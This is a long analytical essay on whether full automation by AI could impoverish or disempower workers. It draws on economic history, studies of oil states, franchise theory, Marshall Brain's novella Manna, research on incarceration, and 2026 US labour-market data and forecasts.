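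Historians disagree about the size of the pause. Gregory Clark thinks wages grew faster than output, which would mean workers gained more than owners did. Allen replies that Clark's output estimates are unconvincing and that even Clark's wage figures show a pause, though a smaller one. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees that output per worker grew faster than the purchasing power of pay, but finds that labour's share of income changed little. Both can be true because workers bought different goods from the ones they made. If bread doubles in price while cloth stays the same, a cloth mill can pay out the same fraction of its revenue in wages and its workers will still be able to buy less bread.

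The choice of dates also matters. ITIF (2020), an American technology think tank, cites Crafts's figures for 1770 to 1820, when wages rose by 12 per cent and output per worker by only 16 per cent. On these figures, owners had little growth to withhold from workers. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, suggests that slow wage growth may have been a good outcome, given how fast the population was growing. Nobody in this dispute claims that the average worker lost most of her pay. The pause is a precedent for workers missing out on growth, rather than for wages falling towards subsistence, as the weavers' did.

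Allen explains the recovery with a model in which capital and labour are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2 in 1810. Inventions made each worker more productive, which had the same effect as adding workers. Capital became scarce, and the rate of profit rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the mid-nineteenth. Owners saved part of their profits, while workers on average saved nothing. Investment rose from about 6 per cent of national income in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s. Once the capital stock caught up, labour became scarce again and wages rose with output.

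A town with 100 weavers and 80 looms shows how this works. If each loom needs one weaver, 20 people have no work and will accept low pay to get it, so most of the gains go to the loom owners. The owners reinvest their profits until the town has 120 looms. Now 20 looms stand idle, and their owners offer higher wages to attract weavers. If the looms could run themselves, the owners could buy 120 or 12,000 without ever running short of weavers.

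Full automation would therefore remove the cause of the recovery. Population growth also held wages back in Allen's model. When he reran it without that growth, wages almost kept up with output, because the new capital didn't have to equip so many extra workers. AI systems that could do any job would be like an enormous increase in the number of workers. But if some essential jobs still needed people, investment could eventually raise wages again, as it does in one of Korinek and Suh's simulations.

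### Generous and neglectful oil states

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and little from taxing its people's work. Drago and Laine base their "intelligence curse" on a comparison with such states, but oil states have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a year per person, and each had an autocrat who had ruled for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor while the president's circle kept the money.

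Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to its ruler's fear of rebellion. Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970, during a Marxist-led rebellion in the province of Dhofar, and used schools, clinics and jobs to win people over. Comparing many countries, they found that threats to overthrow the central government led to better welfare in oil-rich states but not in oil-poor ones. The threats gave rulers a reason to spend their oil money on the population. If they are right, Oman is an encouraging precedent only for people who can still threaten their rulers.

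### Whether oil harms democracy

Votes might protect people better than fear, but oil may make the right to vote harder to win or keep. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 to test whether dependence on oil exports predicted a country's democracy score five years later. He allowed for income, religion, the earlier democracy score, and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Countries that depended more on oil were less democratic, including outside the Middle East. Ross suggested that governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spending high, so people demand less say in government. He also suggested that these governments can pay for more police and soldiers, and that growth based on oil may do little to create the educated, urban workforce that often presses for democracy.

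Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons can make oil appear responsible for the effects of other differences between countries, such as the many between Saudi Arabia and Denmark. Using data going back as far as 1800 for some countries, they tested whether a country became less democratic as it grew more dependent on resources. In general it did not, and in many tests more resource income went with more democracy. They also compared resource-rich countries with similar ones that lacked resources, to estimate what might have happened without the resources. A country's own history can hide a harmful effect. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before it exported oil and still is one, so its record shows no decline in democracy, but it might have democratised without the oil.

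Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the long history mixed two different periods. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the industry and received the money. Andersen and Ross found that oil made a transition to democracy less likely after this change, even in Haber and Menaldo's data. The later period is a better match for AI if governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies. But the finding is about autocracies that fail to democratise, and is much weaker evidence about whether a long-established democracy would collapse.

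### What Norway had before the oil

Norway is the obvious example of a democracy that survived an oil boom. Drillers found its first large oil field in 1969, long after all Norwegian men gained the vote in 1898 and women in 1913. By then the country also had independent courts, a competent civil service and strong trade unions. Parliament set up a fund for the oil money in 1990, and under present rules governments aim to spend about 3 per cent of it a year on average.

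The economists Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik found some statistical support for this explanation in 2006. Dependence on natural resources went with slower growth in countries with weak institutions but not in those with the strongest ones. Botswana also fits the pattern, since its elected government took control of the diamonds soon after independence and used much of the income for schools, roads and clinics. Venezuela fits less neatly, because good institutions developed there after the oil arrived and later failed. It had been a major oil exporter for decades when it became a democracy in 1958, and it stayed democratic for about 40 years before its elected leaders dismantled the checks on their power.

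The Norwegian case is encouraging for countries such as the United States, which had elections and courts long before it had AI companies, but much less so for people in autocracies. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, and their unions can strike, so nobody knows how long the country's institutions would have lasted if oil had also replaced the workers.

### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

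The Gulf monarchies have gone furthest in separating income from work. Only about a tenth of Qatar's residents are citizens. Citizens pay no income tax, receive free schooling and health care, and can usually get a well-paid government job. Migrants, mainly from South Asia and other poorer regions, make up over nine-tenths of the workforce. They work in jobs such as construction and hotel service, and few can ever become citizens.

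Under the kafala sponsorship system, a migrant's right to live in the country traditionally depended on one employer, who could also stop the worker from changing jobs. In 2020, Qatar stopped requiring workers to get their employer's permission to change jobs and introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals, about $275, a month. Human rights groups still report unpaid wages and employers who obstruct people trying to leave.

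Qatar needs migrants rather than citizens to run its building sites, yet it treats its citizens far better. This counts against the claim that rulers look after people because they need their work, since citizenship matters more here than usefulness. A ruler who replaced the migrants with robots might go on supporting the citizens much as before, while the migrants would lose their wages and probably have to leave. Their families abroad, who live partly on the money they send home, would have no claim on the country that owned the robots.

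A state can also pay generous benefits more easily when few people qualify for them. Kuwait has roughly 100,000 stateless residents, the Bidoon, many of whose families have lived there for generations without receiving citizens' benefits. Since 2024 the government has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had acquired it through marriage. A citizen's right to a share of automated production would offer little security if the government could decide each year who counted as a citizen.

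### Why elites conceded the vote

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that European elites gave people the vote to avoid revolution. Giving them money would have been simpler, but people had no reason to believe the money would continue once the danger had passed. The vote made a promise of future payments believable because it let people choose the government that set taxes.

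A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose the poor can threaten revolt only in occasional years, such as after a bad harvest, and that the chance of such a year is q. A successful revolt would give them R every year from then on, after subtracting its costs. The elite can pay at most T in a year of danger and will pay nothing in other years. As before, δ is the value today of a unit received next year. Payments alone prevent a revolt if

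T(1 − δ + δq) ≥ R

If T is 100, δ is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the payments are worth the same to the poor as a steady 19 a year. If revolt would bring them 30 a year, even paying the full 100 today would not prevent it, but a vote that brought them 40 every year would. If the threat never went away (q = 1), the payments would be worth 100 a year and the elite could prevent revolt without giving up any power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain why Germany, with its powerful socialist movement, introduced state pensions before it became a full democracy.

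Britain's Reform Act of 1832 provides some support. In 1830 farm labourers in southern England rioted and smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that constituencies close to these Swing riots elected more supporters of reform in 1831. The prime minister, Earl Grey, said openly that he wanted reform to prevent revolution. But the Act gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, not to the labourers who had rioted. The Chartists, a mass movement that many handloom weavers joined, demanded votes for all men in the 1830s and 1840s without success.

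Other scholars think the elite had something to gain from extending the vote. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that politicians can win a small electorate with favours but have to offer a large one things that benefit nearly everybody, such as clean water. Many of Britain's existing voters wanted sewers and water pipes in their fast-growing cities, so they could favour a wider franchise even if they did not fear a revolt. Historians also point to competition between parties. In 1867 the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli accepted a much larger increase in the electorate than his party had planned, partly to take the credit from the Liberals.

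Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni argue that governments that needed mass armies gave men political rights to make them fight harder. In 1918, after conscripting millions of soldiers, Britain extended the vote to nearly all men and to most women over 30. Daniel Treisman examined democratisations since 1800 and concluded in 2020 that rulers deliberately chose to share power in at most a third of cases. In the others, they lost control through mistakes, such as calling an election they wrongly expected to win.

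If machines could put down any revolt, R in the formula would fall to zero and the elite would not need to make new concessions. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory is less clear about people who already have the vote. Elites have to weigh what they lose under democracy against the losses and dangers of a coup, and obedient machines would make a coup easier. But in a very rich economy, the tax needed to prevent destitution might be so low that owners would gain little by ending the tax. The theory therefore gives most cause for alarm in countries where ordinary people have never had real votes.

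The machines that ended the threat of revolt could also fight foreign armies, so states would no longer need soldiers. Parties would still compete for the votes of people without jobs, who might be most of the electorate, as long as elections decided who governed. Shared needs could also survive, although less surely. Rich Victorians supported public sewers partly because cholera could reach them too, and owners who lived far away from everyone else would have less reason to care. A dictator with excellent AI advisers would presumably make fewer mistakes.

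### Rulers have always needed people to carry out orders

Even the rulers who relied least on their people's work needed soldiers who would obey them. Qaboos had oil, but he needed Omani soldiers, British officers and Iranian troops to defeat the rebels. Teodoro Obiang, the president of Equatorial Guinea, relied for years on a guard of Moroccans. The British government used thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Soldiers can refuse orders, however. In February 1917 the Tsar's government ordered the Petrograd garrison to fire on crowds demanding bread. Some units did, but within days most of the garrison had mutinied, and the Tsar abdicated.

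Drago and Laine argue that AI could be worse than oil because oil money pays for soldiers and officials, while AI and robots could replace them. Replacing them would matter most where the public can now win soldiers over, as it did in Petrograd. It might matter less in Equatorial Guinea, where the ruler's need for loyal guards has given the guards a living but done very little for anyone else. No state has yet governed without human soldiers, police and officials, so no historical case shows how a ruler who needed none of them would treat everyone else.

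## Confinement of people without work, in fiction and in history

Real rulers have always needed human guards, so the most detailed picture of machines guarding a jobless majority comes from fiction. In Brain's *Manna*, the American government keeps the unemployed in windowless dormitories.

### From a headset to a dormitory

Brain begins the story in a burger restaurant in Cary, North Carolina. A program called Manna tells each employee, through a headset, what to do next. Other companies adopt it and their systems exchange records, so a worker who loses one job for being slow can't get another. Everyone under the program earns the minimum wage, because plenty of unemployed people would accept it. Brain assumes that the law allows employers to share what amounts to a blacklist, and that no company gains by outbidding the rest for good workers.

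Up to this point the program mostly manages people. It starts to replace them when a chip company sells an $8,000 vision module that gives robots the one ability they had lacked. The module costs less than a year's full-time pay at the 2003 American minimum wage. Brain writes that about half of American workers have low-paid service jobs and that robots are well suited to those jobs.

The government then replaces welfare payments with a bed and three meals a day, because this costs less. Jacob, the narrator, stays out of the dormitories for years by working as a teacher and then as an administrator. On the day the program dismisses him, it already has data showing that he can't pay his next rent, that no employer wants him and that nobody has offered him a room. Two robots walk him to a bus, ask whether he has any other means of support, and assign him a room under ordinance 605.12b.

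No judge hears his case, which would be hard to reconcile with present American law. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state can't confine a harmless mental patient who could live safely in freedom, alone or with help from willing relatives or friends. The ruling doesn't cover people who couldn't live safely in either way, and the robots' questions establish that Jacob has neither money nor anyone to take him in. The scene also requires an employer's software to have access to bank balances, leases and family records, which different companies and public offices now hold.

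Residents can walk outdoors, but when they get too far from the building, robots politely tell them to turn round, blaming construction work or a rabid dog. Anyone who keeps going gets an injection and wakes up in bed. Cameras and microphones cover nearly all public space, and people who even discuss a protest go to jail. Elections continue, but only candidates backed by the rich can get on the ballot.

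The rest of the scenario depends on those elections, because welfare recipients would be most of the electorate and a party that promised to let them out would win any fair vote. Brain says that the rich came to control the army, the bureaucracy and the robots, but hardly explains how.

### The book's arithmetic

Each dormitory is a cube 417 feet on a side, with space for 76,800 people in rooms 5 feet by 10 with 7-foot ceilings. That many rooms would fit. If floors and pipes add a foot to every storey, the cube has 52 storeys and about 9 million square feet of floor. The rooms take up 3.8 million square feet, which leaves more than half the floor for corridors, bathrooms, lifts and a cafeteria.

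When Jacob arrives, the government is adding bunk beds to double the building's capacity to 153,600 people. At that density, 200 million people would need about 1,300 buildings, which is consistent with Brain's figure of fewer than 1,500. With 100 feet between them, the buildings would cover about 12.5 square miles, less than the 20 the book allows. Only the cafeteria would be too small, because its six shifts of 24,000 people at each meal would leave out 9,600 residents of a full building.

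These calculations leave out farmland. If each person needs the crops from half an acre, 200 million people need 100 million acres, which is more than 12,000 times the area of the cubes. Moving people into the cubes would free the land under their old homes, but they would still need the farmland.

### A safety net without freedom

Jacob says the food is good and the robots are respectful. He is confined but not destitute, so *Manna* contradicts a claim people often make alongside it, that nobody would pay to keep useless people alive. The government has housed Jacob's room-mate Burt in the dormitory for ten years and got nothing in return.

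Supporting people at this standard might cost very little. At $3 a day each, 200 million people would cost about $220 billion a year, or 0.7 per cent of what Americans now produce. If rulers begrudged even that, people would probably go hungry rather than be housed in dormitories. Anyone who predicts dormitories has to explain why rulers willing to pay for food and beds would also pay for guards.

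McQuillan (2022), in *Deep Learning and Human Disposability*, is more worried about abandonment. McQuillan argues that governments short of money use AI to sort people into those who deserve help and those who don't, and that this sorting could end in camps for people the law no longer protects. One example is an American database that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. It has counted prescriptions for sick pets against their owners, and some patients with serious conditions have been unable to get painkillers. With such systems, a person can lose support without knowing why. But McQuillan's argument starts from tight public budgets, and full automation would make a country much richer.

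In the second half of the novella, the same kinds of robots serve people who own them in common. Jacob gets out because his father once bought two shares in a company that has built a new society in Australia. The company sold a billion shares at $1,000 each and spent the money on land, mines and factories. Each shareholder now gets 1,000 credits a week, and one of them explains that many people don't spend them all. Shareholders live as they like. In the closing chapter, Burt spends nearly all his time in virtual reality, while Jacob builds a small house and grows his own food.

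The figures for Australia are less convincing than those for the cubes. The company makes a billion people self-sufficient for about $600 billion, or $600 each. A billion shares would also have left out five in six of the people alive in 2003. Jacob escapes only because of a gift.

Australians live under closer surveillance than people in the dormitories. Implants record everything they see and do, and if somebody seems about to hit another person, a robot referee can take control of the attacker's muscles. Rulers with that power wouldn't need a boundary to confine people. According to Brain, Australians are free because they all help to make the rules that the referees enforce. Equal ownership wouldn't protect them if a small group took over the referees. Brain rules this out by assuming that the machines have a strict moral code and that nobody can reprogram them.

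Graham (2026), in *Work in the Future*, recommends science fiction as a way to help people imagine futures they might want or want to avoid. *Manna* does this well because it distinguishes hunger from captivity and describes particular laws, records and machines that readers can look for in the real world. But a novelist decides what happens, so a novel can't show how likely such a future is. Vivid detail can also make a story seem more probable than it is, even though every added detail is one more thing that would have to come true.

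### Confinement to save money

Giving people without work a basic income, or ignoring them, would be simpler for a government than locking them up. Saving money explains why the government in *Manna* builds dormitories, but not why it stops people from leaving. Letting them leave would not make the rooms more expensive, and the government would save the cost of housing and feeding everyone who left. The government could also have bought shares in the Australian company for all 200 million residents at the original price for $200 billion, less than one year of support at $3 a day per person.

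English workhouses saved money by keeping people away. After 1834, the government wanted able-bodied people who needed help to enter a workhouse, and it wanted life there to be less attractive than the poorest independent labourer's. Staff separated husbands from wives and parents from children, and made inmates do jobs such as breaking stones. Inmates could leave at a few hours' notice. A workhouse place usually cost more than a small allowance paid to someone at home, so the savings came from people who would take almost any job to avoid going in.

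Suppose 100 people would accept an allowance of £5 a year, which would cost £500 in total. If they are offered a workhouse place costing £10 a year instead, and only 20 accept, the total falls to £200. If there are no jobs, all 100 have to accept and the total rises to £1,000. Deterring people from asking for help therefore saves money only while they have some other way to live. Even in Victorian England, most people on poor relief continued to receive it at home.

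### Confinement to prevent unrest

Fear of revolt is a more obvious reason to hold people by force, but it doesn't fit *Manna* well either. Surveillance and robot police have already made riots impossible there, and putting 153,600 people with a shared grievance in one building would be a poor way to stop them from organising. Rulers have often bought peace instead, as Sultan Qaboos did in Oman and the emperor Augustus did in Rome, where he gave free grain to about 200,000 men. Rulers of an automated economy could afford this much more easily.

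Frightened governments have locked up people who had done nothing wrong. During the Second World War, the United States forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent into camps, where it fed and housed them. About two-thirds were American citizens. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the order that excluded them from the West Coast. Courts and elections therefore don't make mass confinement impossible. But the victims were a tiny minority, and the government confined them because it distrusted them, not because they were of no economic use. Many had been running farms and shops.

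### Confinement to clear land

The closest precedent for *Manna* comes from the American West, where settlers and the government wanted the Plains nations' land far more than their labour. The government confined the Lakota to a reservation and used food to control them. It had promised them both the reservation and food in an 1868 treaty. In December 1875 it ordered those living elsewhere to move to the reservation or face the army, and in August 1876 Congress cut off rations until the Lakota gave up the Black Hills.

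Owners can also take land without confining anyone. During the Irish famine, an 1847 law denied public relief to anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre, so many families gave up their farms to get food. Landlords evicted hundreds of thousands of people, and some paid for tenants to sail to North America because that was cheaper than paying taxes to support them. If automation made land very valuable, as Barnett expects, families with small farms might face similar pressure. But most people without property have no land to take, and a landlord who wants a flat back only needs to evict the tenant.

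Brain's explanation is that the rich do not want to look at homeless people. This motive has some basis in current politics, though it may seem too petty a reason to imprison most of a country. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that cities may punish people for sleeping outdoors even if the shelters are full. In July 2025 President Trump ordered officials to encourage committing some homeless people with mental illness to institutions. A payment large enough to cover rent would also get many people off the streets, and if most voters needed it, they would probably prefer it to confinement.

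The people governments have confined often could not vote. Most Lakota were not American citizens in 1876. Until 1918, Englishmen who received poor relief generally lost the vote. Asylum seekers can't vote in the countries that hold them. In early 2020, about 20,000 people lived in and around Moria, a Greek island camp built for about 3,000, and most could not leave for the mainland without permission. These cases make confinement much more plausible for foreigners and small minorities than for a majority of citizens who can still change their government.

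### Forcing people to work

Many laws against idleness had the opposite purpose from Brain's ordinance, because they were made when employers were short of workers. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of England's people in 1348 and 1349, and the survivors could demand higher pay. A royal ordinance of 1349 required people under 60 who had no land, trade or other means of support to work for anyone who wanted them, at the wages usual before the plague. Those who refused could go to prison. The ordinance also banned giving alms to beggars who could work.

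*From Plantations to Prisons* (Rubio-Ramos, 2022) describes a similar response to the end of American slavery in 1865. Southern states passed "Black Codes" that let the police arrest Black people for having no job. In Mississippi, Black workers needed written proof every January that they had work for the coming year. Prisons could then hire out their inmates as cheap labour.

Rubio-Ramos compared Southern counties in the censuses from 1870 to 1940. On average, about 4.2 of every 1,000 Black people were in prison. The rate was about 0.36 per 1,000 higher in counties where slavery had been one standard deviation more common than average in 1860, with no comparable increase for white people. In the parts of Georgia best suited to cotton, arrests of Black people rose just before the harvest. Black imprisonment fell where farms came to need fewer workers, for instance because of new technology.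 If governments imprison people to get their labour, full automation should lead them to imprison fewer people.

### Unemployment and prison

In *Punishment and Social Structure* (1939), Georg Rusche and Otto Kirchheimer argued that a surplus of workers makes punishment harsher. The state has a reason to keep prisoners alive and make them useful when workers are scarce. When workers are plentiful, their lives are valued less, and prison has to be worse than the life of the poorest free worker to deter anyone. The book is mainly about the form that punishment takes, but later researchers tested a related idea, that unemployment increases the number of prisoners even if crime stays the same.

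Much of the early evidence supported them. Inverarity and McCart (1988), in *Punishment and Social Structure Revisited*, noted that several studies of the United States and Western Europe had found this effect. Chiricos and Delone (1992), in *Labor Surplus and Punishment*, reviewed 44 studies and concluded that surplus labour was consistently related to both prison populations and prison admissions, independently of crime. The relationship was clearest in studies that followed one place over time or used data on individuals.

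Critics had two main objections. First, prison also causes unemployment, because it takes people out of the workforce and gives them a record that puts employers off. Unemployment and imprisonment can therefore rise together even if job losses put nobody in prison. Second, the theory needs a mechanism, because even if employers benefit from harsh punishment, it doesn't follow that judges hand down longer sentences for their sake. Chiricos and Bales (1991) also pointed out in *Unemployment and Punishment* that most of the evidence came from totals for whole populations, which can't show whether the people losing their jobs were the ones going to prison.

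The boll weevil, a beetle that destroys cotton, made a better test possible. It spread across Georgia from 1915 to 1920 and farmers could not stop it, so imprisonment could not have caused the loss of work that followed. Muller and Schrage (2021), in *The Political Economy of Incarceration in the Cotton South, 1910–1925*, compared prison admissions in each county before and after the beetle arrived, using counties it had not yet reached to account for statewide trends.

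The beetle raised the rate at which Black Georgians went to prison for property crimes by 36 per cent. The effect was largest in counties that grew the most cotton and almost absent in those that grew little. Admissions for homicide did not rise. The estimated effect on white Georgians was small, but so few of them went to prison that the data can't rule out a larger one.

Muller and Schrage suggest that people who lost their work may have stolen to survive, and that planters stopped protecting people whose labour they no longer needed. Before the beetle came, a planter would often pay a defendant's fine and then force the defendant to work off the debt. This system, known as peonage, was brutal, but it kept people out of prison. Prison admissions rose only for crimes that a court could punish with a fine, as one would expect if planters had stopped paying the fines.

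Rubio-Ramos also studied the boll weevil but found that Black imprisonment fell rather than rose. The difference may come partly from the records. Muller notes in *Exclusion and exploitation* (2021) that census data show where prisoners were held rather than where courts convicted them, while the Georgia records give the county of conviction. The difference may also depend on who could use prisoners' labour. Georgia stopped leasing prisoners to private companies in 1908, so a worker in prison was of no use to a planter.

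Other research on the cotton economy is also divided. *Inequality and the Punishment of Minor Offenders in the Early 20th Century* reports that smaller harvests generally increased the imprisonment of Black men, but noticeably increased the imprisonment of white men only in hard times such as depressions. *When Coercive Economies Fail* finds that the South became less violent, with fewer lynchings, after the boll weevil arrived. Landowners who no longer need workers may have less reason to terrorise them, even if more of those workers end up in prison.

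The beetle had reduced cotton work for a few years, and machines later reduced it permanently. Machines harvested 5 per cent of American cotton in 1950 and nearly all of it in 1970. Almost a third of young Black men had farm jobs in 1940, compared with fewer than 3 per cent in 1970. The national imprisonment rate then rose from about 100 per 100,000 people in 1970 to about 500 in 2010. Muller thinks mechanisation contributed to this rise, but also points to factory closures, rising crime and a political reaction against the civil rights movement. When Muller wrote, nobody had directly measured the cotton harvester's effect on imprisonment.

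This is the best evidence that people who lose their work to machines may also lose their freedom, but the numbers are far smaller than in *Manna*. A rate of 500 per 100,000 meant that one American in 200 was in prison, while the dormitories in *Manna* could hold 200 million people, more than half the country. Muller and Schrage also expect job losses to have less effect on imprisonment where people can live without working. An income from the state would remove the need to steal food, but it would not give employers a new reason to keep people out of prison.

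## Labour market data, surveys and forecasts

In late 2026, American unemployment is low and layoffs are rare, although employers are hiring slowly and workers' share of national income is the smallest on record. The data show nothing like the loss of work that the boll weevil caused in Georgia. But AI still does only a small part of the country's work, so forecasts of wages under full automation have to rely mostly on models and judgement.

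### Jobs and hiring

The American unemployment rate fell to 4.0 per cent in November 2026 even though the number of jobs fell by 6,000, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The labour force, meaning everyone working or looking for work, shrank by about 178,000, and people who stop looking no longer count as unemployed. Economists had expected 90,000 new jobs, and revisions cut 78,000 jobs from the figures for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

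AI is not the obvious cause. Hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses lost 31,000 jobs, more than any other sector Rainey lists, and AI does little of their work. One economist called the report "awesomely strong" and argued that hiring has slowed because most people who want a job already have one. But hourly wages rose by 3 per cent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, so an hour's pay bought about 0.7 per cent less than a year earlier. At that rate, pay would lose half its value in about a century.

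Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that employers laid off about 1 per cent of their workers in October, close to the lowest rate on record. Job openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two fields that seem especially vulnerable to AI. Openings fell by 56,000 in the rest of the economy. However, the hiring rate stayed at 3.4 per cent.

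### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, or about 0.3 per cent of the roughly 1.6 million people American employers lay off each month.

The true number could be higher or lower. Goldman counts a layoff only if the company announces it and names AI as the reason, which leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. But a company with falling sales may attribute layoffs to AI because it prefers to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Some companies may also be cutting staff to pay for AI, whether or not the AI can do the work of those staff. Faisal (2026) points out in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* that Goldman has not shown how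 it arrives at its count.

Monthly figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, show how erratic companies' explanations for the cuts are. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026, about 40 per cent of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October, although AI had not become less capable in between.

Goldman has also modelled AI's net effect on employment. It estimated that, as of June, industries that use AI were losing about 11,000 jobs a month to it, a pace that would remove less than 0.1 per cent of American jobs in a year. Meanwhile, construction employment connected with data centres was 319,000 jobs above its usual trend. AI may therefore be creating more work than it destroys for now, but much of that work is building data centres and ends when they are finished.

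AI-related job losses are still concentrated in a few fields, including marketing, graphic design and customer service. In August, Goldman described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October, they had spread to finance, telecoms and administrative services, according to a Goldman memo cited in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026).

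### Workers' share of income

Pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that, if the trend holds, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of that income. The share is falling because profits are growing faster than pay.

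A separate official measure of labour's share was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The measure covers non-farm businesses and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work, so a self-employed plumber counts as a worker in this measure but not in the other one.

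At least two-thirds of the fall in U.S. workers' share of national income since 1960 happened before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The share was 66.2 per cent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*.

When output per worker grows at 2 per cent a year, average pay falls only if the labour share drops by more than about one percentage point a year. The published share fell by 0.9 points between the first and second quarters of 2026. A year of such declines would cut average pay, but quarterly figures fluctuate and the Bureau often revises them.

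Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in November that AI had so far caused "relatively little displacement" of workers, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He thought the effect on inequality would depend on whether competition made AI cheap for everyone or a few companies kept most of the gains.

### Young workers

Employers can respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners instead of laying people off. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The first version of their study, from 2025, used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of workers. It compared jobs within the same firms so that a bad year at one employer would not look like an effect of AI.

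The Banque de France and Statistics Canada also looked at young people in 2026, while Goldman studied workers who had already lost their jobs. Goldman found the worst effects among people aged 35 and over, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*.

| Study | What it measured | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen | Number of Americans aged 22 to 25 in work | 19% lower in the most exposed jobs, relative to their peers |
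| Banque de France | Permanent hiring of young people, and total headcount | Hiring fell more in exposed occupations, but headcount did not clearly fall |
| Statistics Canada | Hiring, including of young people | Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure, with no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much |
| Goldman Sachs | What happened to workers after a layoff | Those aged 35 and over fared worst |

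These results can all be true. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and each year replaces the 100 who leave. If only 80 leave next year and it replaces them, it will still have 1,000 employees, but there will be a fifth fewer openings for beginners. French employers find it hard to dismiss permanent staff, so they will probably cut hiring first. The young people they don't hire will also be missing from Goldman's study, because someone who was never hired can't be laid off.

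A gap between two groups also doesn't show how many jobs have disappeared. If employment of young people falls from 100 to 90 in exposed jobs and rises from 100 to 111 in other jobs, the gap is 19 per cent, but more young people are in work than before. Some of them may have chosen a different career. The August study, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", evidently does not present the gap as evidence that AI has put large numbers of people out of work.

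The Canadian finding suggests another possible cause. When ChatGPT appeared, central banks were raising interest rates and technology companies were about to end their pandemic hiring boom. Those companies employ many young people in exposed jobs, so a comparison that starts in late 2022 may partly measure the end of the boom. Comparing jobs within the same firm removes some of this effect, but not if a struggling firm cuts its junior programmers before its junior salespeople.

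### Why wages can hold up until the last task goes

Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to draw up a contract, and AI learns to do nine hours of that work. She can now produce ten contracts in the time one used to take. If lower prices bring in enough new clients, she will be as busy as before and may earn more. But once AI can do the last hour's work too, competition can push her fee down to the cost of running the AI, a drop she could not have predicted from her earlier earnings.

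In Korinek and Suh's model, wages across the whole economy follow the same pattern, rising until automation passes a threshold. Rising wages would therefore be weak evidence against a later collapse. Wages can also stagnate for many other reasons, so stagnation would be only weak evidence that a collapse is coming.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by Anthropic, estimates that AI was involved in about 1.4 per cent of all work by mid-2026. It puts the work that AI could affect at about 14 per cent of the total and assumes that people used AI for about a tenth of that. The paper describes three possible paths to 2030, and almost all the difference between them arises after 2027. Before mid-2026, output on the three paths differs by only a few tenths of a per cent, so one would expect the labour market to have been calm so far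 on any of them.

Surveys of companies make AI seem more widespread. Lichtenberg reports that the US Census Bureau finds that 25 per cent of American workplaces use it. But the survey counts a workplace that uses AI for a few emails the same as one that has automated its call centre.

### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) when AI would outperform people at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Such an AI would still fall short of AGI. Assuming this milestone is reached this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's November update on the pace of progress.

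Forecasts of when machines will outperform people at work depend heavily on how the question is worded. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the researchers were asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the two dates should have been nearly the same.

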